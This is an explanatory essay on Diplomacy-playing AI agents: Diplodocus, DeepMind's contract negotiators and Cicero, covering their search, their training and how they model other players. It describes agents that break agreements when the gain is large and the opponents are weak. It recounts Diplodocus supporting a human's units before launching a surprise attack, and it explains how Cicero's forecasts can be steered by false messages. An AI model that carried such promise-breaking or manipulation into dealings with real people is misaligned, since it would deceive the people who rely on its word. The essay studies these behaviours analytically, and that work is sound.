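The average probability of a stab is about 47%, compared with the 10% of such situations in which people stab. This calculation holds Q fixed, but in a real search France might respond to the danger by guarding Marseilles, which would make the stab less attractive. The calculation also omits a step in which Cicero rescales λ according to how uncertain the position is.

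Using several types also keeps the forecast from becoming too extreme. The six types would average about an 18% chance of the stab if it were worth only 0.002, and about 77% if it were worth 0.2. A single λ from the middle of the range, about 0.017, would give 11%, 26% and almost 100% for the three gains. With a range of types, the forecast always allows some chance that Italy plays mostly by habit and will pass up even a large gain.

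The forecast still depends heavily on which types the designers include. Diplodocus used four values, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, on every turn but the first, which would give a 64% chance of a stab in the same example. Bakhtin's group gave every player the same four values with equal probability, so if Italy has attacked three allies in a row and Turkey has attacked none, the search still starts with the same mix of types for both. Any difference between their forecasts has to come from the board, the networks' record of recent orders, and what each player stands to gain.

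It is also unclear what λ measures in a person. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses different values of λ to represent people of different skill levels in the card game Hanabi. Hanabi players share a score, so someone who passes up points has played less well. In Diplomacy, a player who doesn't stab may have missed the chance, or may have seen it and decided to keep their word. Both players would fit a high λ, but a neighbor deciding whom to trust would want to know which kind of player they faced.

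### How Diplodocus was trained

Diplodocus learned through self-play much as DORA did, but its networks started from human imitation instead of random settings, and its search was DiL-piKL. The anchor was trained on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the better half of players. It stayed fixed throughout training, so the search kept pulling the copies back toward human play however long they practiced.

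The anchor largely prevented the drift from human conventions that had hurt earlier agents. As training went on, DORA and a similar agent that started from human data but had no anchor became worse at predicting people. Diplodocus-High continued to predict them accurately as its score improved.

Training with the anchor also gave Diplodocus a better value function. Some Diplomacy positions are safe only if the defender gives the right orders every turn. Pure imitators would sometimes make mistakes, so a value function based on their games would underrate these positions. One based on DORA's games would assume conventions that people don't follow. Diplodocus learned what positions are worth among players who mostly behave like people but blunder less. This seems to have mattered more than the search used during play. Bakhtin and colleagues found that DiL-piKL made little difference when added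 to networks trained only by imitation, but helped a great deal when the networks had also trained with it.

Diplodocus learned the habits in its forecasts by imitating people. It learned the values, and many of the orders it considers, from reward in self-play. The rule for combining habit with gain was specified by hand, as were the four types.

### Predicting habits while playing for gain

When Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves, it uses the whole range of λ for everyone, including itself. When it chooses its own orders, it uses only the lowest value, 0.0001, which makes it the most calculating type. Bakhtin's group explain that the other players don't know which type Diplodocus is. It therefore predicts their moves as if they thought it might play by habit. On the first turn, all the λ values are higher, so that Diplodocus plays a more human variety of openings.

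This is a simple form of belief modeling, since it represents what other players think about the program. But the designers chose that belief, and the program never revises it based on what others have seen the program do. After Diplodocus has betrayed two neighbors, its search still assumes that the other players think Diplodocus is as likely as anyone else to play by habit.

The low λ also makes Diplodocus quick to exploit an opportunity. Suppose the anchor again gives a stab a probability of 0.1, but the stab is worth only 0.001, a thousandth of a win. At λ = 0.0001, the formula gives the stab a probability above 99.9%. Habit therefore strongly affects what Diplodocus expects of other players, but has little effect on its own orders unless two of them have nearly the same value.

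### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus that differed in the types used during training. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Both versions first played against other programs and did far better than any earlier agent, but five of the eight programs in the standard pool of opponents also used DiL-piKL. Diplodocus may have benefited from facing opponents that behaved as it assumed they would.

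People were a fairer test. The tournament in which DORA did poorly had 200 games and 62 human participants, and turns lasted five minutes. The organizers recruited players through webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists, and paid them by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion. Games had no fixed last turn. From 1909, each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year, and from 1913 a 40% chance. (By mistake, a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.)

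The four programs in the tournament played 50 games each and had trained with different assumptions about other players. DORA's training treated everyone as fully calculating. BRBot, a new version of the program that Gray's group had tested, trained against opponents that only followed human habits. The two versions of Diplodocus trained on the assumption that players partly calculate and partly follow habit.

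| Agent | Other players in training | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Partly habitual | 28% | 27% (±4) | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Partly habitual | 29% | 26% (±4) | 3 |
| BRBot | Habitual | 18% | 23% (±4) | 6 |
| DORA | Calculating | 13% | 13% (±3) | 32 |

The ranks, out of 43, come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of a player's opponents and for which power they played. France, for example, is easier to play than England. The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games. Two other people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played only two games and the other only one.

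These results put Diplodocus at the level of expert players, but they don't prove that it was better than the best of them. They are even weaker evidence that a mixture of types is the right model of people. In games with people, Diplodocus-High scored 4 points more than BRBot, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 6. The gap was much larger in games among programs, but most of the opponents there planned ahead, and a program that models its opponents as acting purely from habit will do badly against planners. DORA, which used no human data, clearly failed against people. Modeling people's habits evidently helped a great deal, but the further gain from treating people as partly calculating could be luck.

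### What expert reviewers saw

The three experts who reviewed DORA's tournament games also reviewed the other programs' games. Each expert saw seven games by each program, and no two experts saw the same games. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version.

The experts' comments suggest that Diplodocus was better at signaling like a human than at keeping track of who would respond. One expert found Diplodocus-High good at signaling and forming alliances, but said it often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined. It also frequently tried to ally with a player who was attacking it. A program that inferred its neighbor's goals from repeated attacks should have looked for a different ally. Another expert thought Diplodocus-Low had the opposite problem.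 It seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, so it sometimes abandoned them before its signals had worked.

BRBot showed how easily a program can send signals without any real alliance. It tried to signal cooperation to all the other powers at once, which one reviewer considered equivalent to signaling nothing, and it remained ready to stab any of them.

### Friendly supports before an attack

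A fuller account of playing against Diplodocus appeared in August 2026 in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behavior. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes several of Diplodocus's strategies.

As Germany, which people usually play with armies, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and tried to take Scandinavia. This left its western border weak, so the plan depended on France not attacking. Most French players had a chance to attack but didn't. Zijlstra says this was because they didn't see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. In another game, as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured territory there, and ended in an extremely strong position.

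The German strategy is what one would expect from a program that had learned about human habits. Leaving the border open would be foolish if France took every gain on offer. But the same choice could come from a value function that had learned only that these positions usually turn out well. Another explanation, from *AI Finds A Way*, is that reinforcement learning favors the highest average score while people give more weight to the worst case. Zijlstra thinks experienced players, including himself, could raise their average with the German opening, but he dislikes the risk of throwing away a good game.

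In the most striking story, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centers, which players often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where they stood, although this had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took the support as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

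There are simpler explanations for what Diplodocus did than that it gained Zijlstra's trust in order to betray it, though we would probably say that of a person who did the same. That explanation would require Diplodocus to represent what Zijlstra believed and to plan several turns ahead.

#### Supports as a human custom

The help page of vDiplomacy, a site for online play, tells players in games without messages that they can show friendly intentions by not attacking or by trying to support another player's units. In *Is it still Diplomacy if there is no press?* (2018), a discussion on webDiplomacy's forum, one player lists support orders and the building of unthreatening units as ways to negotiate an alliance. Diplodocus did both with Zijlstra, and its anchor came from games played on webDiplomacy. (Another player in that discussion replies that without messages it is possible to mislead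 but impossible to lie, because nobody can make a promise.)

Under the piKL formula, a custom could also survive in a program that plays almost entirely for points. A unit with nothing useful to do might either hold or support a neighbor. If both orders have the same expected score, the exponential terms cancel and Diplodocus chooses between them in the same proportions as the anchor, whatever the value of λ. This works only when the scores are nearly equal, because at λ = 0.0001 a difference of 0.00007 doubles the odds of the higher-scoring order. But one would expect nearly equal scores when the orders have no tactical purpose.

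#### Supports that pay

Diplodocus may also have learned that friendly supports are worth giving. Its networks receive recent orders as well as the board, so the value function can rate the same position more highly after a support. Training anchored its copies to human habits, and people who have just received support are presumably less likely to attack. A copy that gave tactically useless supports could therefore have scored slightly better. DORA could not have learned this in the same way, because nothing in its training tied its copies to how people react to signals.

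If this happened, Diplodocus had learned something about how its orders affect other players. It could have learned this without representing trust, just by associating a support with a safer border.

Neither explanation requires a plan to betray Austria. Diplodocus searches one turn ahead and calculates its orders afresh each turn, without storing a plan. Supporting Zijlstra could have been the best choice while Austria was well guarded, and attacking could have become the best choice once it wasn't. The low λ that Diplodocus uses for itself would make such a switch abrupt. Diplodocus could still act much as if it had a plan, because its value function might reflect the chance of a later attack. Copies that attacked exposed neighbors in practice games would have scored well, which would raise the value of positions with such a neighbor.

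#### Zijlstra's reading

Zijlstra can reliably say how the supports affected him, but he couldn't observe why Diplodocus gave them. A useless support followed by a crippling attack is also easier to remember than one followed by nothing, so we can't tell from his story how often the two went together. The expert reviewers disagreed about Diplodocus-Low's signals. One described many of its supports as meaningless, while another thought it signaled alliances in very human ways.

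The signals most likely take their form from custom, since people commonly use the same ones. The attack fits a program that plays for gain and recalculates every turn. There is no good evidence that Diplodocus represented Zijlstra's trust or meant to exploit it, though it may have learned that supports make neighbors less dangerous.

Researchers could check this last possibility. One of the Cicero paper's authors wrote in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that Meta had released its code and models, and that the tournament games are on webDiplomacy. They could take a position where Diplodocus gave a useless support and compare the expected scores it calculates for supporting and for holding. If the scores are equal, the support was probably a habit copied from people. If supporting scores higher, they could remove the support from the value function's order history while leaving the board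 unchanged. If the advantage then disappears, Diplodocus had learned that the signal itself was worth points.

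## Agents that negotiate through fixed contracts, and what happens when promises are broken

Programs negotiated in Diplomacy long before they could write fluent English, using small formal languages invented by their designers. Diplomat, which Sarit Kraus and colleagues built at the Hebrew University in the 1980s, used such a language to exchange proposals with human players. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) says that Diplomat stored its agreements, the relations between the other players, and estimates of each player's personality, including their loyalty and willingness to take risks. It used the relations to look for dangerous coalitions (Kraus and Lehmann, *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment*, 1988). Diplomat correctly predicted in 92% of 63 cases whether an ally intended to keep an agreement, but Kraus's group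 did not report how often allies kept their word. If they did so roughly nine times in ten, a program that always trusted them would have done about as well.

DAIDE, a shared platform for Diplomacy programs, later gave them a common language. *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* covers offers of peace, alliances and specific orders. It also lets a program accuse another of breaking its word and receive an apology. The language contains no model of other players, so designers had to decide what each program should record. DipBlue, which Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis describe in *DipBlue* (2015), keeps a trust score for each opponent. The score starts at 1, falls when the opponent attacks or breaks a deal, and rises when the opponent keeps a deal or leaves DipBlue alone while close by. DipBlue is less inclined to attack players it trusts and more inclined to grant their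 requests. It did best alongside a program that couldn't detect betrayal, and less well alongside a second DipBlue, which could.

Unlike these early tests, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022) separately measures how much a program gains from making agreements and how much from breaking them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind started with the no-press agent that Anthony's group had trained, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They added a way to negotiate and stopped training the policy and value function. Every agent therefore has the same habits and judges positions in the same way, and the agents differ only in whether they negotiate and how they treat their agreements.

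### Two kinds of contract

A contract lists the orders that each of two players may give on the next turn, and it expires after that turn. Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of contract.

Under a peace contract, neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or stay in a supply center that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Peace takes effect only if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once.

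A full-order contract fixes what every unit of both players will do. Each player may offer one to every other player, then chooses a single contract from those it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both players choose it, so the players compete for partners.

In the first experiments contracts were binding. To predict a player who has signed one, an agent removes the forbidden orders from that player's policy and scales up the rest:

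probability of *a* under the contract = ordinary probability of *a* / total ordinary probability of all allowed orders

In the earlier example, the Italian army in Piedmont had probabilities of 0.6 for holding, 0.3 for attacking Marseilles and 0.1 for moving to Tyrolia. A peace contract with France rules out the attack, so the forecast becomes 0.86 for holding and 0.14 for Tyrolia.

### Simulating a deal before proposing it

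To decide whether to offer Italy peace, France simulates the next turn many times. It first draws all seven players' orders from their ordinary policies and averages the values of the resulting positions. It then redraws any French or Italian orders that would break the peace and takes the average again. If the second average is higher, France makes the offer. The calculation assumes that nobody else reaches an agreement that turn.

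Suppose France is equally likely to support the move into Burgundy or to take Spain. With the values from the earlier example, its expected value is about 0.18 without peace and 0.20 with it, so it proposes peace. Italy would give up the chance to attack Marseilles but no longer have to worry about a French attack, and it will propose peace only if its own expected value also rises.

Full-order contracts are harder because there are far too many to check. France samples possible orders for both sides, keeps the most promising ones, and scores every combination of them:

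score of a deal = (France's gain over having no deal) × (Italy's gain over having no deal)

A deal's score is the product of the two players' gains, or zero if either player would be worse off. This formula is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, and it favors balanced deals. A deal that adds 0.04 to France's chance of winning and 0.01 to Italy's scores 0.0004, while one that adds 0.025 to each scores 0.000625. France has a selfish reason to offer the second deal, since Italy is more likely to choose it.

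Italy may also turn France down because Austria has offered something better. The agent allows for this by simulating the bargaining between all pairs of players. It assumes each pair would agree on its highest-scoring deal, then raises each player's no-deal value to reflect the best deal available elsewhere. It repeats this several times. When the real offers arrive, it ranks them with the same scores.

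This comes closer to modeling goals than the no-press agents' searches do, because France predicts which offers Italy would accept from what Italy would gain and what its alternatives are. But France estimates Italy's gains with the same value function that Italy uses, much as DORA did among its own copies. Kramár's group also did not test the agent with people.

The researchers ran tests of 10,000 games each, with one to six negotiators and silent agents in the other seats. Negotiators using full-order contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those using peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If the largest figure comes from games with six negotiators, each of them won about 15.6% of the time and the silent agent about 6.3%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so in those games the silent agent lost much more from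 the agreements than any one negotiator gained.

### Breaking a contract when it pays

Kramár's group then made the contracts non-binding, as agreements are in the real game, and introduced agents that could break them. These "deviators" negotiate the same way as the original agents, called Baseline Negotiators, but choose their orders differently afterward. Baseline Negotiators still keep every contract and expect their partners to do the same.

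A Simple Deviator signs a contract, then chooses its orders as if it hadn't, ignoring both its own promise and its partner's. It still won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators, presumably because its partners gave up some of their best orders and prepared for cooperation it didn't provide.

A Conditional Deviator calculates whether a breach would pay:

1. It samples ways the next turn could go, drawing only permitted orders for partners who have signed a contract with it.
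2. It tests a range of its own orders against these samples, including orders that break the contract, and notes the best.
3. It does the same using only orders that keep the contract.
4. If the best order from step 2 has a higher expected value than the best from step 3, it breaks the contract. Otherwise it keeps it.

The Conditional Deviator has a built-in assumption that anyone who signs a contract will keep it, so it doesn't estimate how honest its partner is. The assumption is always true of Baseline Negotiators.

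A full-order contract can make a stab more attractive. Suppose France and Italy sign a contract under which France moves its Marseilles army to Spain and Italy holds in Piedmont. Italy then has good reason to expect Marseilles to be empty, which makes attacking it less risky.

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Being able to make agreements had given Baseline Negotiators an advantage over silent agents, but it became a serious weakness against a player willing to break its agreements.

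### Two ways to respond to a breach

Kramár's group designed two kinds of agent to defend against deviators. Both act like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

Binary Negotiators refuse to make any more contracts with the offender. Sanctioning Agents go further and choose their orders partly to hurt it:

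score of an order = own expected value − α × offender's expected value

DeepMind's summary of the work, *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), calls the Sanctioning Agent "an opponent with a grudge". The researchers set α to 1, so lowering the offender's chance of winning counts as much as raising the agent's own. The agent would accept a loss of 0.02 in its own chance of winning to reduce the offender's by 0.03.

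The only thing these agents remember about each player is whether that player has broken a contract with them. They ignore betrayals of anyone else. This record is much cruder than DipBlue's trust score, though Diplodocus had no lasting record of this kind.

Binary Negotiators made the Conditional Deviators' advantage much smaller and in some mixes of players removed it, although deviators could still have an advantage when few Binary Negotiators were playing. Sanctioning Agents were more effective, and whenever they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

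The number of agents of each type affects the outcome because each victim punishes only those who cheated it. A lone deviator that breaks its word to everyone soon has six enemies. But a lone Sanctioning Agent among six deviators has to fight many offenders at once, which weakens its own position.

But the Conditional Deviator is easy to beat because it can't foresee being punished. It looks only one turn ahead, and its value function comes from games without contracts, so it doesn't account for retaliation. It therefore breaks a contract for even the slightest expected gain, often early in the game, when the other player has many turns left to retaliate. These results show that punishment defeats a shortsighted agent that breaks contracts, but not that it would lead a smarter one to keep them.

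### Training a breaker against punishers

To find out, the researchers built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until a good moment to break one. It decides using two numbers:

- **Gain:** how much more the best order is worth than the best order that keeps the contract.
- **Danger:** how strong the opponents would be after the breach. This is the value of the strongest contract partner or the combined value of all the players outside the pair, whichever is smaller.

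The second part of the danger measure covers endgames between two leading players. Suppose France has a 45% chance of winning after a breach and its partner Italy has 50%. Italy is strong, but it already has strong reason to attack France, so breaking a promise would make little difference. The danger is therefore only 5%, the other players' combined chance of winning.

The Learned Deviator breaks its first contract when the gain is above one threshold and the danger is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. Kramár's group tried a grid of threshold settings, playing one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents in more than 40,000 games for each setting. The best settings gave these results:

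| | Peace contracts | Full-order contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

If every game has one winner, this tiny 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games instead of an equal share of 14.3%. Some of it could be luck, because a win rate of this size has a standard error of nearly 0.2 percentage points over 40,000 games, and the researchers picked the best result from many settings.

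The Learned Deviator waits to break a promise until its partners are weak or the game has become a contest between two players, so it was probably often ahead before the breach. Its high win rate in games with a breach therefore doesn't show that breaking a promise is a good way to win. To measure what the breach added, one would have to replay the same positions with the contract kept.

The share of contracts kept can also be misleading. Agents can sign contracts on every turn of a game that lasts about 100 turns, so a player could keep hundreds of promises, break one at the decisive moment, and still have an excellent record. Kramár's group say, however, that the Learned Deviator broke contracts in only a few games.

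Holding back from betrayal makes sense when a breach has lasting consequences. Early in the game, a betrayed partner has many turns in which to retaliate and refuse useful deals. Near the end, it has few turns left and may be too weak to do much in them. Breaking a promise is worthwhile only when the immediate gain is larger than these future losses.

Kramár's group found it striking that people also sometimes keep their promises for a long time before one crucial betrayal. They suggest that the game rewards this strategy, so both people and programs end up using it. The resemblance is partly built in, because the designers set the Learned Deviator to look for a large gain and weak opponents. But they did not specify how long it should wait, and the same two thresholds could have produced frequent early betrayals if those had won more games.

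### Where the incentive to be honest came from

Very little of this behavior was learned during the study. The policy and value function came from earlier training on human games and self-play. The designers defined what counts as an agreement or a breach and how victims respond, and they had agents expect their partners to keep agreements. Training the Learned Deviator only involved choosing two thresholds. It didn't have to discover that betrayed players retaliate or that weak ones are safer to betray.

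Simulation and training showed when each of these built-in behaviors helps an agent, which nobody could have predicted from the design alone. An agent tuned only to win did best by keeping nearly all its contracts. The result could have been different if punishment had been too weak to matter in such a complicated game, or if a careful agent had found many safe chances to break its contracts. This is good evidence that self-interest can produce reliable promise-keeping without a built-in preference for honesty, provided that the other players can be counted on to punish a breach.

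The study gives much less reason to think that such punishers would appear by themselves. A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to hurt a player who has already cheated it. Punishment can't undo the damage, and any deterrent effect also benefits every other player. An agent concerned only with its own score would often do better not to punish, which is the same as setting α to zero.

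When Kramár's group examined what would happen if Sanctioning Agents could change their behavior, they found only a near-equilibrium, because the agents had some incentive to break contracts and to stop punishing when it weakened their own position. Cooperation can be fully stable in simpler repeated games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation in Diplomacy could gradually erode, and suggest having the same agents meet over many games or giving them reputations. Either change would give an agent something to gain later from a punishment that weakens its position now.

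Honesty also depends on what an agent intends when it makes a promise, not only on whether it keeps it. Kramár's group call the Learned Deviator's communication almost entirely truthful because it nearly always does what it agreed to do. But all the deviators negotiate by the same calculation as a Baseline Negotiator, which assumes that both sides will comply, and they consider a breach only after the contract is signed. Even a Conditional Deviator that breaks its word at every opportunity has no plan to do so when it makes the promise. None of these agents can mislead a partner on purpose, because they would have to take a later breach into account while still negotiating, for example by offering France a deal because it would leave Marseilles empty.

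## How Cicero predicts what other players will do

Kramár's negotiators make contracts that list specific orders, so it is always clear what a partner has agreed to. Cicero negotiates in English, where an offer can be vague, conditional or false, and where players can tell each neighbor something different. It predicts each player's moves with the same kind of planning as Diplodocus, which weighs the moves a player would usually make against the moves that would gain that player the most. The main change is that Cicero's estimate of a player's usual moves depends on what the players have said.

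Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it gives the orders from its latest plan. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe the planning cycle, which has five steps:

1. A model trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and estimates how likely each player is to give various orders. These estimates are the anchor policies.
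2. Cicero keeps 35 candidate sets of orders for each player.
3. It runs DiL-piKL, the version of the search with several types of player, six times. Each run covers only Cicero and one opponent and produces a forecast for that opponent.
4. It combines the six forecasts, adjusting them for agreements between opponents that it can't observe.
5. It chooses its own best orders against the combined forecast.

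### Habits that depend on the conversation

Cicero's anchor policy comes from a language model whose input includes players' messages, while Diplodocus took its anchor from a network that used only the board and recent orders. Meta's researchers trained Cicero's model on a collection of webDiplomacy games that includes 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games. The model learned to predict all seven players' orders from what one of them could see, which is all the information Cicero has during a game. When it predicts Austria's orders from England's side, its input includes Austria's messages to England but not Austria's messages to Italy.

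To make its short list, Cicero draws 30 sets of orders for each player from the anchor policy. It also draws up to 1,024 sets from a faster network that was trained by self-play and reads no messages. It keeps the 30 that this network rates most likely, which can include strong moves that people rarely make. The anchor policy then rates all 60 sets, and the 35 most likely go into the search. Cicero can therefore overlook a strong attack if people rarely made that kind of move after a similar conversation.

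Cicero would be easy to fool if it simply followed the anchor. In one test position, an imitation model playing England gave a 94% probability to carrying an army to Norway. Russia, which much preferred that army in Belgium, then thanked England for agreeing to send it there. England had never agreed, but the model now gave Belgium 85%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat such thanks as a sign that the move was coming, because people usually send them only after a real agreement. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives a similar example in which a player gets a program to abandon Paris by pretending that the program had already agreed to leave.

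Cicero also does better against programs that imitate people when it sends more friendly messages. In simulated games against six of these programs, its average score rose from 32.0% to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. Brown's group think the imitators had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well. Cicero, unlike the imitators, checks whether a friendly move is worth making. Against six copies of Cicero, the talkative version scored 15.7%, which is not clearly different from an equal share of 14.3%.

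### A separate search for each opponent

Diplodocus runs one search for all seven players. This makes sense when everyone has the same information, but in full-press Diplomacy each pair of players can talk privately. If Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, a single search could predict that France will respond to the plan, even though France has never heard of it.

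To predict France's orders, Cicero runs a search that uses only the board, the recent orders and the messages between Cicero and France. In each of 256 rounds, Cicero picks orders for itself and France as Diplodocus's search does. It then draws the other five players' orders from the self-play network, based partly on the first two players' orders, and scores the result with the value function. After the last round, Cicero keeps the probabilities for France's orders as its forecast.

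The search also produces probabilities for Cicero's own orders. These represent what France might expect Cicero to do, given what the two have said to each other, and Cicero doesn't use them as its plan. This belief modeling goes further than Diplodocus's because the expectation changes with the conversation.

In one of the tests described earlier, France and Austria secretly agree to attack Venice, and Italy learns of the plan in only one version of the game. If Cicero played France, it would correctly leave its talks with Austria out of its forecast for Italy. But if Austria leaked the plan, Cicero would make the same forecast unless Italy's messages or orders suggested that it knew. This is because Cicero's designers wrote the rule about who knows what, and under that rule opponents don't pass on what Cicero tells them.

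Cicero starts with the same six values of λ for every opponent, but first multiplies them by

√(variance + 0.01²) / 0.05

The variance measures how much a player's expected score changes across 100 simulated ways the turn could go. Brown and colleagues added this step after noticing informally that people seem to react less to a given difference in value when a position is uncertain. In the earlier example of a stab worth 0.02, a player with λ of about 0.01 attacked 46% of the time. In a completely quiet position, the factor is 0.2 and the forecast rises to nearly 100%. If the expected score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is about 2 and the forecast falls to 23%.

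### Agreements that Cicero cannot see

The six forecasts can each be reasonable but misleading when combined. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't determine which, but it should predict a French move and a German support order that match.

Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other six players' orders from its separate forecasts. It then gives each combination a weight:

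weight = probability of the whole combination / product of each player's separate probabilities

Both parts of this ratio come from the self-play network, which has learned how players' orders are correlated. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to Ruhr and Munich for each country, and a 90% probability to France and Germany matching. Each matching pair then has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the players chose independently, so its weight is 0.45 / 0.25, or 1.8. Each mismatched pair has a probability of 0.05, so its weight is 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2.

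Now suppose France's messages lead Cicero to expect the move to Ruhr with a probability of 0.8, while it has no idea which move Germany will support:

| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Ruhr | Munich | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Munich | Munich | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Munich | Ruhr | 0.10 | 0.02 |

What France told Cicero has raised the predicted chance that Germany supports a move to Ruhr from 50% to 74%, although Germany has said nothing. Cicero still has no access to what France and Germany agreed. It has only applied the usual pattern of coordination to this case.

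### England's three replies

To illustrate the effect of conversation, Brown and colleagues use a position in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England and both would benefit from stopping. Cicero has proposed a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers compare three possible replies from England.

In the first, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

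In the second case, England refuses, saying that France has been hostile all game and might betray it. Cicero now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third reply, England also agrees, but only if France moves its units from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in Kiel and Holland, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

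The board is identical in all three cases, and the value function doesn't take messages as input, so England's words affect the plan only through the anchor policies. After the first reply, the anchor presumably favors a retreat because people who write such messages usually do retreat. The third reply probably also raises the anchor's probability of a French withdrawal, since people often do what they have been discussing. A model that only imitated people might withdraw, but Cicero's search gives the withdrawal a low expected score. Cicero doesn't have to decide whether England is lying, and it would make the same plan if England had sent the same words sincerely.

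The researchers picked this position to show how the mechanism works, so it doesn't tell us how often such forecasts are right. There is some broader evidence from Cicero's games with people, where Brown and colleagues counted support orders between Cicero and another player that matched the move actually made:

| Orders used for the comparison | Matching supports per game |
|---|---|
| Cicero's plan at the start of the turn, before any messages | 2.1 |
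| Cicero's final orders | 2.6 |
| Orders that Diplodocus-High would have given | 1.6 |
| Human players' orders | 3.5 |

Talking with other players evidently helped Cicero coordinate with them, though it still coordinated less well than people do. The comparison somewhat favors Cicero's final orders, because the other players had also settled their moves after talking to it.

Cicero may also benefit from reading messages even when it sends none. Against six imitators, a version that read messages but sent none scored 13.7%, while one that did neither scored 10.8%. The standard error of this difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so luck could explain much of it.

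### Forecasting without a lie detector

Cicero predicts what a player will do from what people usually do after similar messages and from whether the player would gain by acting differently. It does not estimate whether a message is deceptive.

Italy's promise to leave Marseilles alone shows how these two influences combine. Suppose people in Italy's position attack 30% of the time if they have promised nothing, and 10% of the time after a promise. With Cicero's six values of λ, and without the rescaling step, the average forecasts of an attack are:

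| Effect of the attack on Italy's expected score | Forecast without a promise | Forecast after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.02 | 13% | 4% |
| Gains 0.002 | 41% | 18% |
| Gains 0.02 | 65% | 47% |

When Italy would lose by attacking, the promise makes Cicero almost certain that Marseilles is safe. When Italy would gain 0.02, Cicero still expects an attack nearly half the time. It is allowing for a broken promise without judging whether Italy meant it. (Like the earlier example, this calculation holds the expected scores fixed.)

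In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Cicero's value function to build a lie detector. It calculates three numbers for a proposed deal. Suppose that, in the earlier example, Italy suggests that France move its Marseilles army to Spain and promises not to attack. France's expected value from moving to Spain is 0.21 if Italy keeps its promise and 0.12 if Italy breaks it. Its expected value from staying to support Paris is 0.19 if Italy keeps its promise.

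- The "bait" is what France gains by accepting a sincere offer, here 0.21 − 0.19 = 0.02.
- The "switch" is what France loses if it accepts and Italy breaks the promise, here 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09.
- The "edge" is how much better Italy's planned attack does if France accepts than if the army stays.

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a classifier on these numbers and the text of each message. They tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had labeled as lies. It flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19, but it missed the other 61 lies. Of those, 41 contained no proposal that the researchers' software could turn into orders.

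Cicero's search already considers what Italy would gain from an attack, so it uses some of the same evidence as a lie detector. Cicero could also have remembered the detector's verdict and trusted Italy less for the rest of the game, but a detector that misses three-quarters of lies would have given it a very incomplete record.

### When Cicero drops a promised move

Cicero chooses its own orders with a simpler formula:

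choose the orders *a* with the highest value of u(*a*) + 0.003 × log τ(*a*)

Here u(*a*) is Cicero's expected score against the combined forecast, and τ(*a*) is the probability that its anchor policy gives those orders after the conversation. The 0.003 is a λ near the bottom of the range Cicero assumes for other players, so conversation affects Cicero's forecasts much more than its own orders, as habit does in Diplodocus.

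Suppose Cicero has promised a move to which the anchor gives a probability of 0.9, and the only alternative has 0.1. Cicero will switch if the alternative's expected score is higher by more than

0.003 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1) = 0.003 × log 9 ≈ 0.0066

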